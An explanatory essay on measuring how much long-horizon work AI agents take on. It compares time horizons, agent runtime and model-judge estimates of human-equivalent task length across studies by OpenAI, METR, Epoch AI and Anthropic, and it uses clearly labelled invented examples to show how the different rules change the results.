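# Measuring how much long-horizon work AI agents take on

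## Five quantities that are easily confused

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. For example, a chatbot can explain how to merge two spreadsheets, while an agent can open them, merge them, check the totals and save the result. Software engineers adopted agents first, and the best-known agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are still coding tools. OpenAI released Codex in limited form in April 2025, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data.

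Companies that sell AI agents publish figures on how much work their customers hand over, and the figures point to increasingly long tasks. The main example, OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), reports that the share of individual Codex users with at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. The estimate doesn't measure how long the agent ran or the longest job the model can manage.

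### Turns, threads and tokens

A turn is one user message and everything the agent does until it stops or hands back control. A thread is a series of turns in one conversation, each building on the earlier ones; some companies call much the same thing a session. A token is the unit of text, roughly a word fragment, that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for.

The end of a turn is partly a matter of convention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, ends a turn when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as the command-line activity between one human input and the next, then groups turns into sessions because productivity measures fit that level better. It can also be hard to tell which requests belong to the same thread. Anthropic can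 follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it cannot reliably link separate requests that arrive through its API, so its researchers had to analyse single tool calls for that traffic.

In chat products, one question brought one answer within seconds, so the number of messages was a tolerable measure of usage. With an agent, "fix the typo in line 12" is one message, and so is "move this application to the new database", which may start hours of work. A better agent can even reduce the message count, because it needs fewer corrections on the same job. Earlier research studied conversations, but Johnston and colleagues conclude that the unit to study is the delegated workflow.

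The line between chat and agent is less clear than the product names suggest, however. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy for agent work, since a simple exchange can involve a tool and a long agent task can involve few.

### What each quantity measures

Human-equivalent length measures the size of a task as the estimated time an experienced person would need to do it without AI. Usually nobody has done the task by hand, so there is no recorded time, and providers use a model judge, a language model prompted to rate how long the task would take a person.

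Agent runtime is the time an agent spends working, summed over its turns. Idle time spent waiting for an answer does not count. If one person runs several agents in parallel, the agents' combined runtime for a day can exceed 24 hours.

Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure. It describes a model and the software around it and does not involve customers.

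Active users are the people who used a product at least once in a given period, commonly a week or 28 days. Someone who asked for one spelling correction counts the same as someone who ran four agents all week.

Token volume is the amount of text a model read or wrote, and totals differ in which tokens they include. A product's share of tokens can be very different from its share of users. Among people on personal plans who used ChatGPT or Codex in a 28-day window, fewer than 1% used Codex, but Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 16.5% of that group's output tokens.

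| Quantity | Question it answers | Where the number comes from | What can move it while the work stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent length | How big was the task? | An estimate, often from a model judge, in hours of a person's time | A different judge, or a different idea of an "experienced" person |
| Agent runtime | How long did the machine work? | Product logs, in hours of machine time | A faster model |
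| Time horizon | How big a task can a model do? | A test on a set of tasks with human times attached | A different set of test tasks |
| Active users | How many people use it? | Account records over a fixed window | A longer window |
| Token volume | How much text did the model process? | Usage or billing records | An agent that reads the same file again at every step |

Three of the five quantities can be expressed in hours, but those hours measure different things. Some reports also give a fourth kind of hours, the time people themselves spend using the tool. Anthropic gave an average of 20 hours per user per week when it introduced a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. That figure is neither runtime nor human-equivalent length, although a headline could easily present it as either.

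### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's chance of success at each human task length, and the agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and the people attempting them have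 no background on them, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

The method needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 METR was running short of them. Its January suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the group meant it. On 8 May 2026 METR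 added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

METR has since changed the tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. That should raise the 16-hour ceiling, but it doesn't correct older readings above it. Anyone who quotes a horizon now has to name the suite, and should be wary of fitting one trend line to readings from both suites.

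Even below the ceiling, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be much harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

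### Five hours beside 42 minutes

Anthropic's February 2026 study addresses a likely confusion between how long a task would take a person and how long an agent works in a single turn. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

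METR's five hours and Claude Code's 42 minutes could describe the same job, because the first is a person's working time and the second is the agent's. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and at seven times faster, a five-hour task takes about 43 minutes. Agents in METR's test also work without interruption, whereas in Claude Code a single clarifying question ends the turn, so a large job can spread over many short turns. And the percentile ranks turns by duration, whether or not the work succeeded.

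The newsletter Latent Space described Anthropic's chart of turn length as somewhat different from METR's but "directionally similar". The similarity is weak evidence, because turn length depends on much besides capability. Faster models shorten turns, and more ambitious requests lengthen them. The longest turns became shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled. Anthropic guessed that the causes were the new users and a return from holiday projects to work tasks.

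Anthropic's study says in a footnote that it makes no attempt to reason across the two metrics, but its main text concludes that together they suggest users grant models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true, but the comparison cannot establish it without the missing quantity, the human-equivalent length of what people asked Claude Code to do. The study makes a better argument elsewhere, that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas growth driven by capability alone would have come in jumps. Any gap between tests and practice could also have another explanation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on internal use at OpenAI and Google that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of task that agents manage in real work. On that view, users who give models less latitude than the benchmarks suggest are judging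 the models correctly.

OpenAI's reporting also mixes the two kinds of hours. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI also counts "agent workdays", which are eight-hour blocks of running time, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The number of agent workdays per researcher per day rose from 0.5 to 5.7. The latter is about 46 hours of machine time, which is possible only because researchers run agents in parallel. It does not mean that each researcher gained the output of nearly six colleagues.

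### One invented task

This example and its numbers are invented. An accountant asks an agent to reconcile fourteen months of supplier invoices across two bookkeeping systems and write up the discrepancies. The agent works for 38 minutes, then stops to ask which exchange-rate rule applies. The accountant is in a meeting and answers two hours later. The agent works for another 22 minutes and delivers a draft. She asks for one more column, which the agent adds in 6 minutes. Her own work, including checking the results, takes 25 minutes.

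- **Human-equivalent length:** 10 hours, on a model judge's estimate of what an experienced accountant would need.
- **Agent runtime:** 38 + 22 + 6 = 66 minutes, or 1.1 hours, over three turns in one thread. The two-hour wait does not count.
- **Time horizon:** 6 hours at 50% success and 1 hour at 80%, from a test of the same model on software tasks some months earlier.
- **Active users:** one.
- **Token volume:** 2.4 million tokens read and 60,000 written.

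The message count would be three, the same as for someone who asked a chatbot three trivia questions. Dividing 10 hours by 1.1 hours gives a ratio of about nine, but this doesn't measure how much faster the accountant became, because it leaves out her 25 minutes.

If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, a model with a six-hour horizon has a 1 / (1 + (t/6)^b) chance of completing a task of t hours. The 80% reading fixes b at ln 4 / ln 6, or about 0.77, which gives the model roughly a 40% chance of finishing a ten-hour task. One such success therefore does not raise its horizon to ten hours. Even the 40% holds only if invoices resemble the software problems in the test, which is doubtful.

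If the provider swaps in a model that runs twice as fast and otherwise behaves identically, runtime falls to 33 minutes and the other four figures stay the same. If the accountant instead discovers a month later that the agent applied the exchange-rate rule to the wrong invoices, none of the five figures changes.

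## Estimating how long a person would have taken

The accountant's ten hours were given in the example. A real company has to estimate the hours for work that nobody did by hand, often for thousands of tasks, so it gives a model judge some record of the work and asks for a number. Somebody first has to decide what counts as one task, what kind of person to assume is doing it, which of that person's hours to include and how to treat work that failed. Each decision can change the estimate severalfold.

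Four organisations have published enough detail to compare. Johnston and colleagues ran gpt-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with a prompt of a few sentences on requests from a 0.1% random sample of personal Codex accounts. In February 2026 METR ran two models in sequence over 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, adapted METR's method to 7,524 changes in Codex's public source code repository. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the oldest of the four studies, covers 100,000 conversations from the chat product Claude.ai and estimates both how long people spent with AI and how long they would have needed without it.

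| | What the judge rates | What it reads | Judge | Imagined worker | Failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | One user request | A Codex transcript, extent unstated | gpt-5-mini | "An experienced human" | No rule, so it counts in full |
| METR | One session | The user's messages, the code changes and GPT-4o's summaries of what the agent did | GPT-5 | Experienced engineer with full context | Zero |
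| Epoch AI | One merged code change | Title, description, line counts, commit messages and a sample of the changed lines | Median of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Experienced engineer who already knows the code | Drops out, because nobody merged it |
| Anthropic | One conversation | The conversation | Claude | Competent professional with all relevant context | No explicit rule |

### Request, session or merged change

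OpenAI's unit is the request, one per turn. That suits a study of delegation because people hand over work through requests, and they tend to hand over the big piece first. Johnston and colleagues found that in May 2026, opening requests passed the one-hour mark more than twice as often as the fourth requests in a thread.

The length of a request depends on how people phrase their work, though. A user who asks for a whole application in a single message has made a twenty-hour request, while a user who asks for the same application in twenty steps has made no request longer than an hour or so. If better agents lead people to ask for everything at once, requests get longer even when the applications stay the same size. OpenAI could fairly answer that it set out to measure this change in habits, but the change isn't evidence that people are building more. A short message can also start a long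 task. If a user replies "yes, go ahead" to a plan for a day's work, a judge that reads only that reply can't estimate how long the work would take.

METR rates the whole session and tells the judge that one task may stretch over many exchanges, so corrections count as part of the task they belong to. But the judge reads each transcript separately. If a developer gives up in one session and starts the same job again in another, the hours for both can count, and work still counts even if a later session undoes it. Anthropic has a similar problem with chat, since users may work on one document across several conversations.

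Epoch AI rates individual pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code that colleagues usually review before someone merges them into the main version. Merging is a human decision that leaves a public record, so nobody has to guess from the tone of a conversation whether the work was acceptable. However, a pull request doesn't always contain only new work. Developers sometimes write code elsewhere and add it as one change, as they did with the first import of the Rust version of Codex, and sometimes they restore code from a change they had reversed. A judge that reads one pull request at a time can't detect this, so Epoch AI identified six such cases by their titles and removed them. A pull request can also take several days, so Epoch AI spreads its hours evenly over the days on which the contributor recorded changes to it.

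Counting only merged changes leaves out advice, investigations, discarded prototypes and all work outside software, such as an accountant's reconciliation.

### What OpenAI's judge read

The judge in the Codex paper had access to Codex transcripts, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper. The paper's main text describes a prompt that "analyzes the text of a subset of queries", which sounds as if the judge read only what the user typed. The prompt in the appendix suggests that the judge saw more. It instructs the judge to estimate the time needed to complete "the substantive user request in this Codex conversation" and to ignore system, developer, environment and tool instructions as well as copied helper text. It also includes a rule about what a "transcript" mostly contains. These rules would be unnecessary if the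 judge saw only the user's typed request.

So the judge read a record of the conversation and had to pick the request out of it. Johnston and colleagues report estimates turn by turn, but they don't specify whether the transcript for a fourth turn stopped at that turn or ran to the end of the thread, or whether it included the agent's replies and the files it produced. If the judge saw the whole thread every time, it could have given a small fourth message as long an estimate as the opening request. Estimated length dropped after the first turn, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale.

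The gap matters most for vague requests. "Build me an online shop" could be an afternoon's work or a year's. A judge that sees the finished shop can estimate the work from it, while a judge without the result has to imagine how good a shop the user wanted. In either case, OpenAI asked for the time needed to fulfil the request, regardless of how close the agent came to fulfilling it.

### Whom the judge should imagine

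"An experienced human" doesn't specify what the person has experience of. The phrase could describe a skilled engineer who has never seen the project, a skilled engineer who works on it every week, or the user who wrote the request. The newcomer is usually slowest because they have to learn how everything fits together. METR and Epoch AI both ask how long someone who already works on the project would take, and Epoch's prompt tells the judge not to count any time for learning the code base. Anthropic assumes a competent professional with all relevant context, background information and tools, and acknowledges that this leaves out the cost of hiring such a person and explaining the job.

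METR's time-horizon tests are based on how long tasks take newcomers, so its two lines of work measure hours on different scales. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an insider four, so a share of "eight-hour requests" is directly comparable to an eight-hour time horizon only if both count hours for the same kind of worker.

The actual user can be faster or slower than the imagined worker. METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in, and METR concludes that an estimate for a generic experienced engineer probably overstates the time they save. For non-specialists, such an estimate understates the time saved. According to OpenAI, more than a quarter of what its own business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. When a recruiter has an agent write a script, an experienced programmer might have needed forty minutes to write it, while the recruiter might have needed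 a week or would never have tried. The forty-minute estimate is a fair measure of the script's size, but it greatly understates what the agent did for her.

The prompt in *Working with AI* (2025), which measures how far generative AI applies to different occupations, specifies a worker with average expertise in the role. This probably gives longer times than specifying an experienced worker would, though the two should be close for simple tasks.

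To check whether the wording of the reference worker matters, Anthropic reran the estimates on 1,800 conversations per version, describing the worker as an "employee with appropriate skills" in one and as a "skilled professional" in another. The estimates from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. These high correlations show that the versions put tasks in much the same order, but not that their estimates were similar in size. If one wording doubled every estimate, the correlation would still be 1, and far more tasks would pass any fixed threshold. The descriptions that Anthropic names are also near-synonyms. Comparing a newcomer with an insider, or an insider with the user, would have been more informative.

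To measure a trend in the size of requests, one can estimate the time for any clearly described worker, as long as the description never changes. Time saved has to be measured against how long the user would have taken. A comparison with METR's horizons requires an estimate for the newcomer.

### Which hours count

OpenAI's prompt restricts the estimate to active, hands-on work and excludes waiting, approvals, software builds and the AI's own running time. Epoch AI also excludes meetings and waiting for reviewers or automated checks, but explicitly counts the time an engineer needs to understand the relevant code and to design, write, test and debug the change. Understanding the relevant code is hard to separate from learning the code base, and it is most of the work in a sixty-line repair to a subtle timing bug. Anthropic gives its judge no rule about what to count and asks only how many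 hours the professional would need.

Johnston and colleagues describe a task above the eight-hour line as more than a full day of work. But these are hands-on hours, and few office workers get eight uninterrupted hours on one task in a day, so the eight-hour label, if anything, understates how long the task would take.

The agent's habits can inflate an estimate too. Agents write longer design documents than a human engineer would, and they introduce small bugs and then repair them. METR tells its judge to count the time needed to arrive at a design but not the time needed to write it up at the agent's length. It also excludes repairs to trivial mistakes that an experienced engineer wouldn't have made, and explanations of code that the agent wrote in the same session. METR still found some of this overhead hard to separate, such as when the agent breaks a job into small steps that a person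 would skip. OpenAI's approach has an advantage here, because a wordy answer adds nothing to the estimate if the judge really does rate the request.

Estimating the time saved also requires measuring how long the person worked with AI. The time savings factor is the time the work would have taken without AI divided by the time it took with AI. METR measures time with AI from timestamps. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message, but only once if they were using several sessions. Half an hour spent checking the agent's code without typing a message therefore adds no time, while one quick message counts as ten minutes.

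Anthropic can't measure how long a user spent from a chat transcript alone, so it uses a second prompt, in which Claude estimates that time from the number of messages and plausible speeds for reading, thinking and typing. The prompt allows for work outside the conversation that bears directly on the task, but Claude can't see that work, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. In Anthropic's most striking example, the same model estimated that curriculum development would take 4.5 hours without AI and that it took 11 minutes with it. Neither time was measured.

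### Work that failed

OpenAI's prompt returns zero minutes if there is no substantive request, but it doesn't check whether the agent succeeded. A ten-hour job counts as ten hours whether the agent does it perfectly or badly, and if the user sends the whole job again, that counts as another ten hours.

This is defensible for measuring how much people try to hand over, and the paper's wording mostly fits that purpose, with the abstract using the term "request complexity". OpenAI's accompanying post, however, puts a heading about agents working longer hours on harder tasks above the chart of request sizes, although the chart shows what people asked for. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) goes further, describing the 70.2% of sampled users with a request above one hour as users with a request estimated to save more than an hour of human work. The procedure can't support that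 claim, because the judge never assessed whether the agent finished and no one subtracted the user's own time. The same article correctly reports the eight-hour figure as work that people delegated.

Growth in the estimated length of requested tasks also fits two explanations. Agents may have become good enough that people trust them with longer tasks, or people may have heard that agents can do anything and be asking for more than they get. Both probably happened, and the estimates can't separate the two effects.

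METR's rules come closest to measuring output. Its judge identifies which requests succeeded and estimates time only for those. Rejected work scores zero, as does work the user abandoned for a different idea and work that exists only because there is an agent, such as configuring its instructions or looking for an earlier session. Success is hard to judge from text. METR's rules treat "looks good" as success, "try again" as failure, and moving to a new topic without complaint as success, but frustrated developers don't always complain. The judge is given an example in which a user leaves after a failed attempt and the right answer is zero, yet METR reports that it still tends to count the work as successful when a user quits without explicit disapproval.

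Anthropic asks its judge for the time to complete "the tasks done by the Assistant", which could mean only what Claude accomplished or everything it worked on, so the judge has to choose. *Working with AI* handles this more clearly by using two labels. Its judge marks each conversation as not complete, partially complete or complete, and separately decides whether the chatbot at least halved the time needed at equivalent quality. The second label is less precise than an estimate in hours, but separating completion from time saved is worth copying because it lets readers see how much of the long work was finished.

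### The prompt and the model behind it

The four prompts vary widely in length. OpenAI's is a single paragraph and asks only for the number. Anthropic's has the judge write two to five sentences of reasoning first. Epoch's fills a page, listing what to count and what to leave out and warning that a large mechanical edit may take only minutes. It tells the judge to go through the steps a person would take, then give one estimate for the whole task instead of adding up the steps, which would count overlapping work twice. METR's has ten numbered instructions and five worked examples.

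A long prompt has the benefit of making the estimation rules explicit. Because METR wrote down that agent set-up counts as zero, a reader who disagrees can object or rerun the analysis with a different rule. With a short prompt, the model supplies its own rule, which may vary between requests and which readers cannot look up.

Because agent transcripts are long, METR first uses GPT-4o to summarize what the agent did and produced between one user message and the next, keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then reads the condensed transcript. If a summary describes half-finished work as complete, GPT-5 has little besides the code and the user's reaction to reveal the error.

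The choice of model affects the estimates more than the effort the model spends. When Epoch AI had 20 randomly chosen pull requests estimated again with much more reasoning, the median estimate changed by only 10.1%. Providing file-reading tools and the complete code change, instead of a sample, produced a median change of 0%. Twenty is a small sample, but the differences between models were far larger across the full data. Epoch AI used three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The models agreed almost perfectly on which pull requests were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but assigned them different numbers of hours.

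Taking the median of three models' estimates limits the effect of one unusual judge, but it doesn't correct a bias that all three share. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own models to judge work done with their own products. I know of no evidence that this skews the estimates, and METR used an OpenAI model to rate work done with Anthropic's products, but a panel of models from several companies would easily remove the concern. For measuring a trend, it is more important to score every month with the same judge and prompt. If a company switched halfway through to a judge whose estimates run 2.5 times higher, its customers would suddenly appear much more ambitious.

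How close any of these judges comes to real human times is a separate matter, and the evidence on it is thin.

### One session under every rule

The following session and its numbers are invented. One morning, a developer at a small online retailer makes five requests to a coding agent. To isolate the effect of the rules, suppose that every judge knows exactly how long an engineer familiar with the code would need.

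1. She asks for a button that exports orders to a spreadsheet, with tests (3 hours). The agent delivers it without the tax column.
2. She points out the missing column, and the agent adds it (half an hour as a request by itself). She accepts the export and merges it.
3. She asks why last night's data import was slow (2 hours). The agent finds the cause. No code changes.
4. She has the agent write itself a reusable set of instructions for checking exports (1 hour).
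5. She asks it to make the payment system accept three new currencies (9 hours). She reads the result, types that it is wrong and throws it away.

| Request | Johnston and colleagues | METR | Epoch AI | Anthropic, attempts count | Anthropic, only finished work counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Missing column | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow import | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
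| Agent instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Currencies | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Result | Longest request: 9 hours | Session: 5 hours | Merged change: 3 hours | Conversation: 15 hours | Conversation: 6 hours |

Under procedures other than OpenAI's, the missing column adds no time, because a person building the export would have included it from the start. OpenAI doesn't add requests together, so it counts this user as having crossed the eight-hour line based on the one piece of work she threw away.

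If the user had closed the window instead of typing that the payment code was wrong, METR's judge might well have treated her silence as approval and counted the session as 14 hours of work instead of 5.

In this example, a newcomer would need 5 hours for the export, 4 for the import question and 14 for the currencies. The developer, who wrote much of this code, would need 1.5, 1 and 6 hours. The agent's instructions take anyone an hour.

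| Rule | Newcomer | Engineer who knows the code | The developer herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest request | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Net successful output of the session | 9 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Merged change | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Whole conversation, attempts count | 24 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Whole conversation, only finished work counts | 10 | 6 | 3.5 |

The estimate for the same morning's work varies sixteenfold, from 1.5 to 24 hours, even if the judges make no mistakes. METR, Epoch AI and Anthropic specify a person who has the context, which is the middle column. OpenAI's "experienced human" could fit any of the three columns, and in the last one the estimate no longer crosses the eight-hour line.

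Different models also give different estimates for the same request. If three models rated the currency request at 6, 9 and 15 hours, the highest estimate would be 2.5 times the lowest, the same ratio Epoch AI found on its median pull request. The median estimate would put the request over eight hours, but a provider that happened to use only the model with the lowest estimate would put it under eight.

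The time she spent with the agent is also uncertain. Suppose her messages, including the final complaint, fall into five different ten-minute windows. METR's method gives 50 minutes, and dividing 5 hours of accepted work by 50 minutes gives a time savings factor of 6. But she also read the payment code for half an hour without typing anything. Including that time brings her total to 80 minutes and lowers the factor to 3.75.

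## Checking the estimates against real human times

A model judge can rank tasks correctly by size and still get the hours wrong for every one. Epoch AI's three judges ranked pull requests almost identically, but their highest and lowest estimates for the median pull request differed by a factor of 2.5. Whatever the real time was, at least one judge must have been off by a factor of about 1.6 or more.

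Estimates can rank tasks in the right order without being calibrated, meaning that the hours themselves are right. A correlation measures ranking, and researchers usually compute it on the logarithms of the times so that a few very long tasks don't dominate.

Suppose four tasks take people 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. If one judge triples each time, its estimates are 45 minutes, 3 hours, 12 hours and 48 hours. If another pulls the times towards one hour, its estimates might be 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours and 4 hours. Both sets of estimates correlate perfectly with the real times on a log scale. But only one task takes more than eight hours, while the first judge's estimates put two tasks above that threshold and the second's put none.

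*AgentTime* (2026) measures squeezing with the compression exponent, the slope β in log(estimate) = α + β log(real time) + error. The tripling judge has a slope of 1 and the squeezing judge a slope of 0.5. *AgentTime* applied this measure to models predicting their own running time rather than human time, but one of its results is relevant here. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast about an hour and a half for most tasks. Claude looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. For Codex, whose runs averaged about 18 minutes, the same guess was four times too long. A judge can therefore be right on average while barely responding to the length of the task.

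The four organisations checked their human-time estimates in very different ways.

| | What the judge rated | Yardstick | Correlation | Error in the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | 1,000 random contest problems | Mean of the five fastest solve times; difficulty score | 0.65; 0.69 | Generally longer than the fastest times |
| Anthropic | 1,000 software tickets | Tracked working time | 0.46 (log) | Short tasks too long, long tasks too short |
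| METR | 34 Claude Code transcripts | Staff members' own estimates | 0.83 (log) | Typically a factor of 2 to 3, mostly too long |
| Epoch AI | 7,524 merged code changes | The other two model judges | 0.95 to 0.98 (log) | Unknown, as there are no human times |

### Contest problems and the fastest solvers

Codeforces is a competitive programming website that publishes a difficulty score and the quickest solve times for each problem. Johnston and colleagues gave their judge 1,000 random problems from the site and compared its estimates with both. The estimates were generally longer than the average of the five fastest times, which they attribute to those times being set mostly by competitive programmers.

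That explanation is fair, but it also means the check can't calibrate the judge even on short problems, because the five fastest people in a large field are much faster than the "experienced human" in the prompt. If they solve a problem in 10 minutes and the judge estimates 40, the estimate could be too high, about right or even too low for an ordinary professional.

The estimates rank the problems better than the 0.65 correlation may suggest. The average of five record times is noisy because it depends on who happened to compete that day, and that noise lowers the correlation. However, Codeforces problems and their difficulty scores are public. If some were in gpt-5-mini's training data, its estimates may reflect difficulty it had already learned rather than inferred from the problem text.

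This evidence does little to validate an eight-hour threshold. Contest problems are meant for contests that last a few hours, so the fastest solvers finish long before eight hours and the sample has little or nothing near that mark. Contest problems are also hard because the solver has to find an idea, whereas a day's work on a real application is mostly reading existing code, changing many files, testing and finding out what the customer meant. Finally, a contest problem comes with a complete statement, but the judge in the Codex study had to pick a request, often a vague one, out of a transcript.

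Johnston and colleagues conclude only that their prompt and model are "able to distinguish between simple and complicated tasks", and the correlations show this for programming puzzles. The share of users above eight hours, which comes from the same estimates, depends on their scale, which nobody has checked. The claim that requests have become more complex is better supported because it depends mainly on how the estimates rank tasks.

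### Tickets with tracked hours

Anthropic's check is the only one of the four that uses recorded times for ordinary work. The data come from Jira, a program in which software teams list their tasks as "tickets". Developers on open-source projects had estimated how long each ticket would take and later tracked the time they spent. For 1,000 of these tickets, Anthropic compared both Claude's estimates and the developers' estimates with the tracked time.

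| Who estimated | Rank correlation | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten tickets with their real times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers', which is true of the rank correlations. The gap is wider on the log scale, where the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in real time and Claude's for about 21% (the squared correlations). But the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took, while Claude had only the title and description. The developers' correlations may also be inflated, since someone who forecast four hours could be inclined to log about four. Showing Claude ten worked examples moved its two correlations by a few hundredths in opposite directions, which could easily be noise.

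Claude's estimates were also too long for short tickets and too short for long ones, and it overestimated more often than it underestimated. Anthropic infers that real tasks vary in length more than its results suggest and may be slightly shorter overall. With an eight-hour threshold, overestimating puts some shorter tasks above the threshold, while underestimating long tasks leaves some of them below it.

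Some compression is sensible. When a ticket's title and two-sentence description tell you little, the best guess is close to the average time for a ticket. A judge that reads the finished work has more information and might compress less, although nobody has tested this against tracked time.

The test also used a different procedure from the one behind Anthropic's published results. For the tickets, Claude had to answer with only a number, whereas for the 100,000 conversations it read the whole exchange and reasoned for a few sentences before answering. The second procedure may well be better, but the ticket results don't measure its accuracy, and Anthropic lists the lack of real-world validation as a limitation.

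An independent test found similar faults in other models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro task descriptions, with reference points to anchor the scale, and asked how long an expert would take. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles with recorded times for the first human solve, both models ranked the tasks correctly but consistently overestimated the times. Part of the excess may arise because the first solver is again an unusually quick person. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that people had sorted into four time bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours, both models' estimates covered too narrow a range and separated the longer bands poorly.

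Liu and colleagues propose replacing the judge with a statistical model. They infer each task's difficulty from which AI models succeed at it, then convert difficulty into time using METR's tasks. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates fell between half and double the recorded time, but they left out the tasks that no model solved, which probably included some of the longest. The method only works if many models attempt the same task and something can score the attempts, so it can't rate a request that one customer made once.

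### Agreement with people's guesses

METR's log correlation of 0.83 is the highest of the three that involve people, but it compares the judge's estimates with human estimates, not measured times. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own Claude Code sessions would have taken without AI, and one staff member estimated eight more from only the resulting pull requests and issues. On average the judge came within a factor of 2 to 3 of these estimates, though a few were further off.

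METR notes that 0.83 is higher than both the 0.67 of Anthropic's developers and Claude's 0.46 to 0.48, but the tests were different. METR's judge read a record of completed work, and METR compared its estimates with guesses made afterwards. Anthropic's developers and Claude made forecasts from a ticket, which Anthropic compared with logged hours. People and models can also make the same mistake. If both underestimate debugging time, their estimates will agree but be too low.

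As a rough calculation, if the staff's guesses track real time about as well as the Jira developers' did (0.67), and the judge's estimates contain no information about real time beyond what those guesses capture, the judge's correlation with real time would be 0.83 × 0.67, or about 0.56. The true figure could be higher, since staff looking back at finished work know more than a developer reading a new ticket. The 0.83 is also uncertain because the sample is small. Even 34 independent pairs would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.91, and these pairs come from only a handful of people.

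In most of the 34 cases the judge's estimate was longer than the actual human time, partly because it estimated the time for a general engineer instead of a specialist and tended to count abandoned work as done. METR also asked several staff members, on a few working days, how many times faster they had been with Claude Code. Every answer was below the figure METR had calculated from the judge's estimates, and most fell below its 90% confidence interval.

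METR did not separately validate the judge's decisions about which requests succeeded, although some of the 34 sessions contain failures. METR concludes that the method should be able to distinguish between people who work at the same speed with AI, people who work 10 times faster, and people who work 100 times faster. An error of a factor of 2 to 3 is small enough for that, but it makes a six-hour task much harder to tell from a nine-hour one.

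Epoch AI did not compare its estimates with real human times, and it states that METR's validation doesn't transfer directly to judges that read code changes instead of transcripts. Agreement among its three judges can't replace that comparison, because all three could make the same error and still agree.

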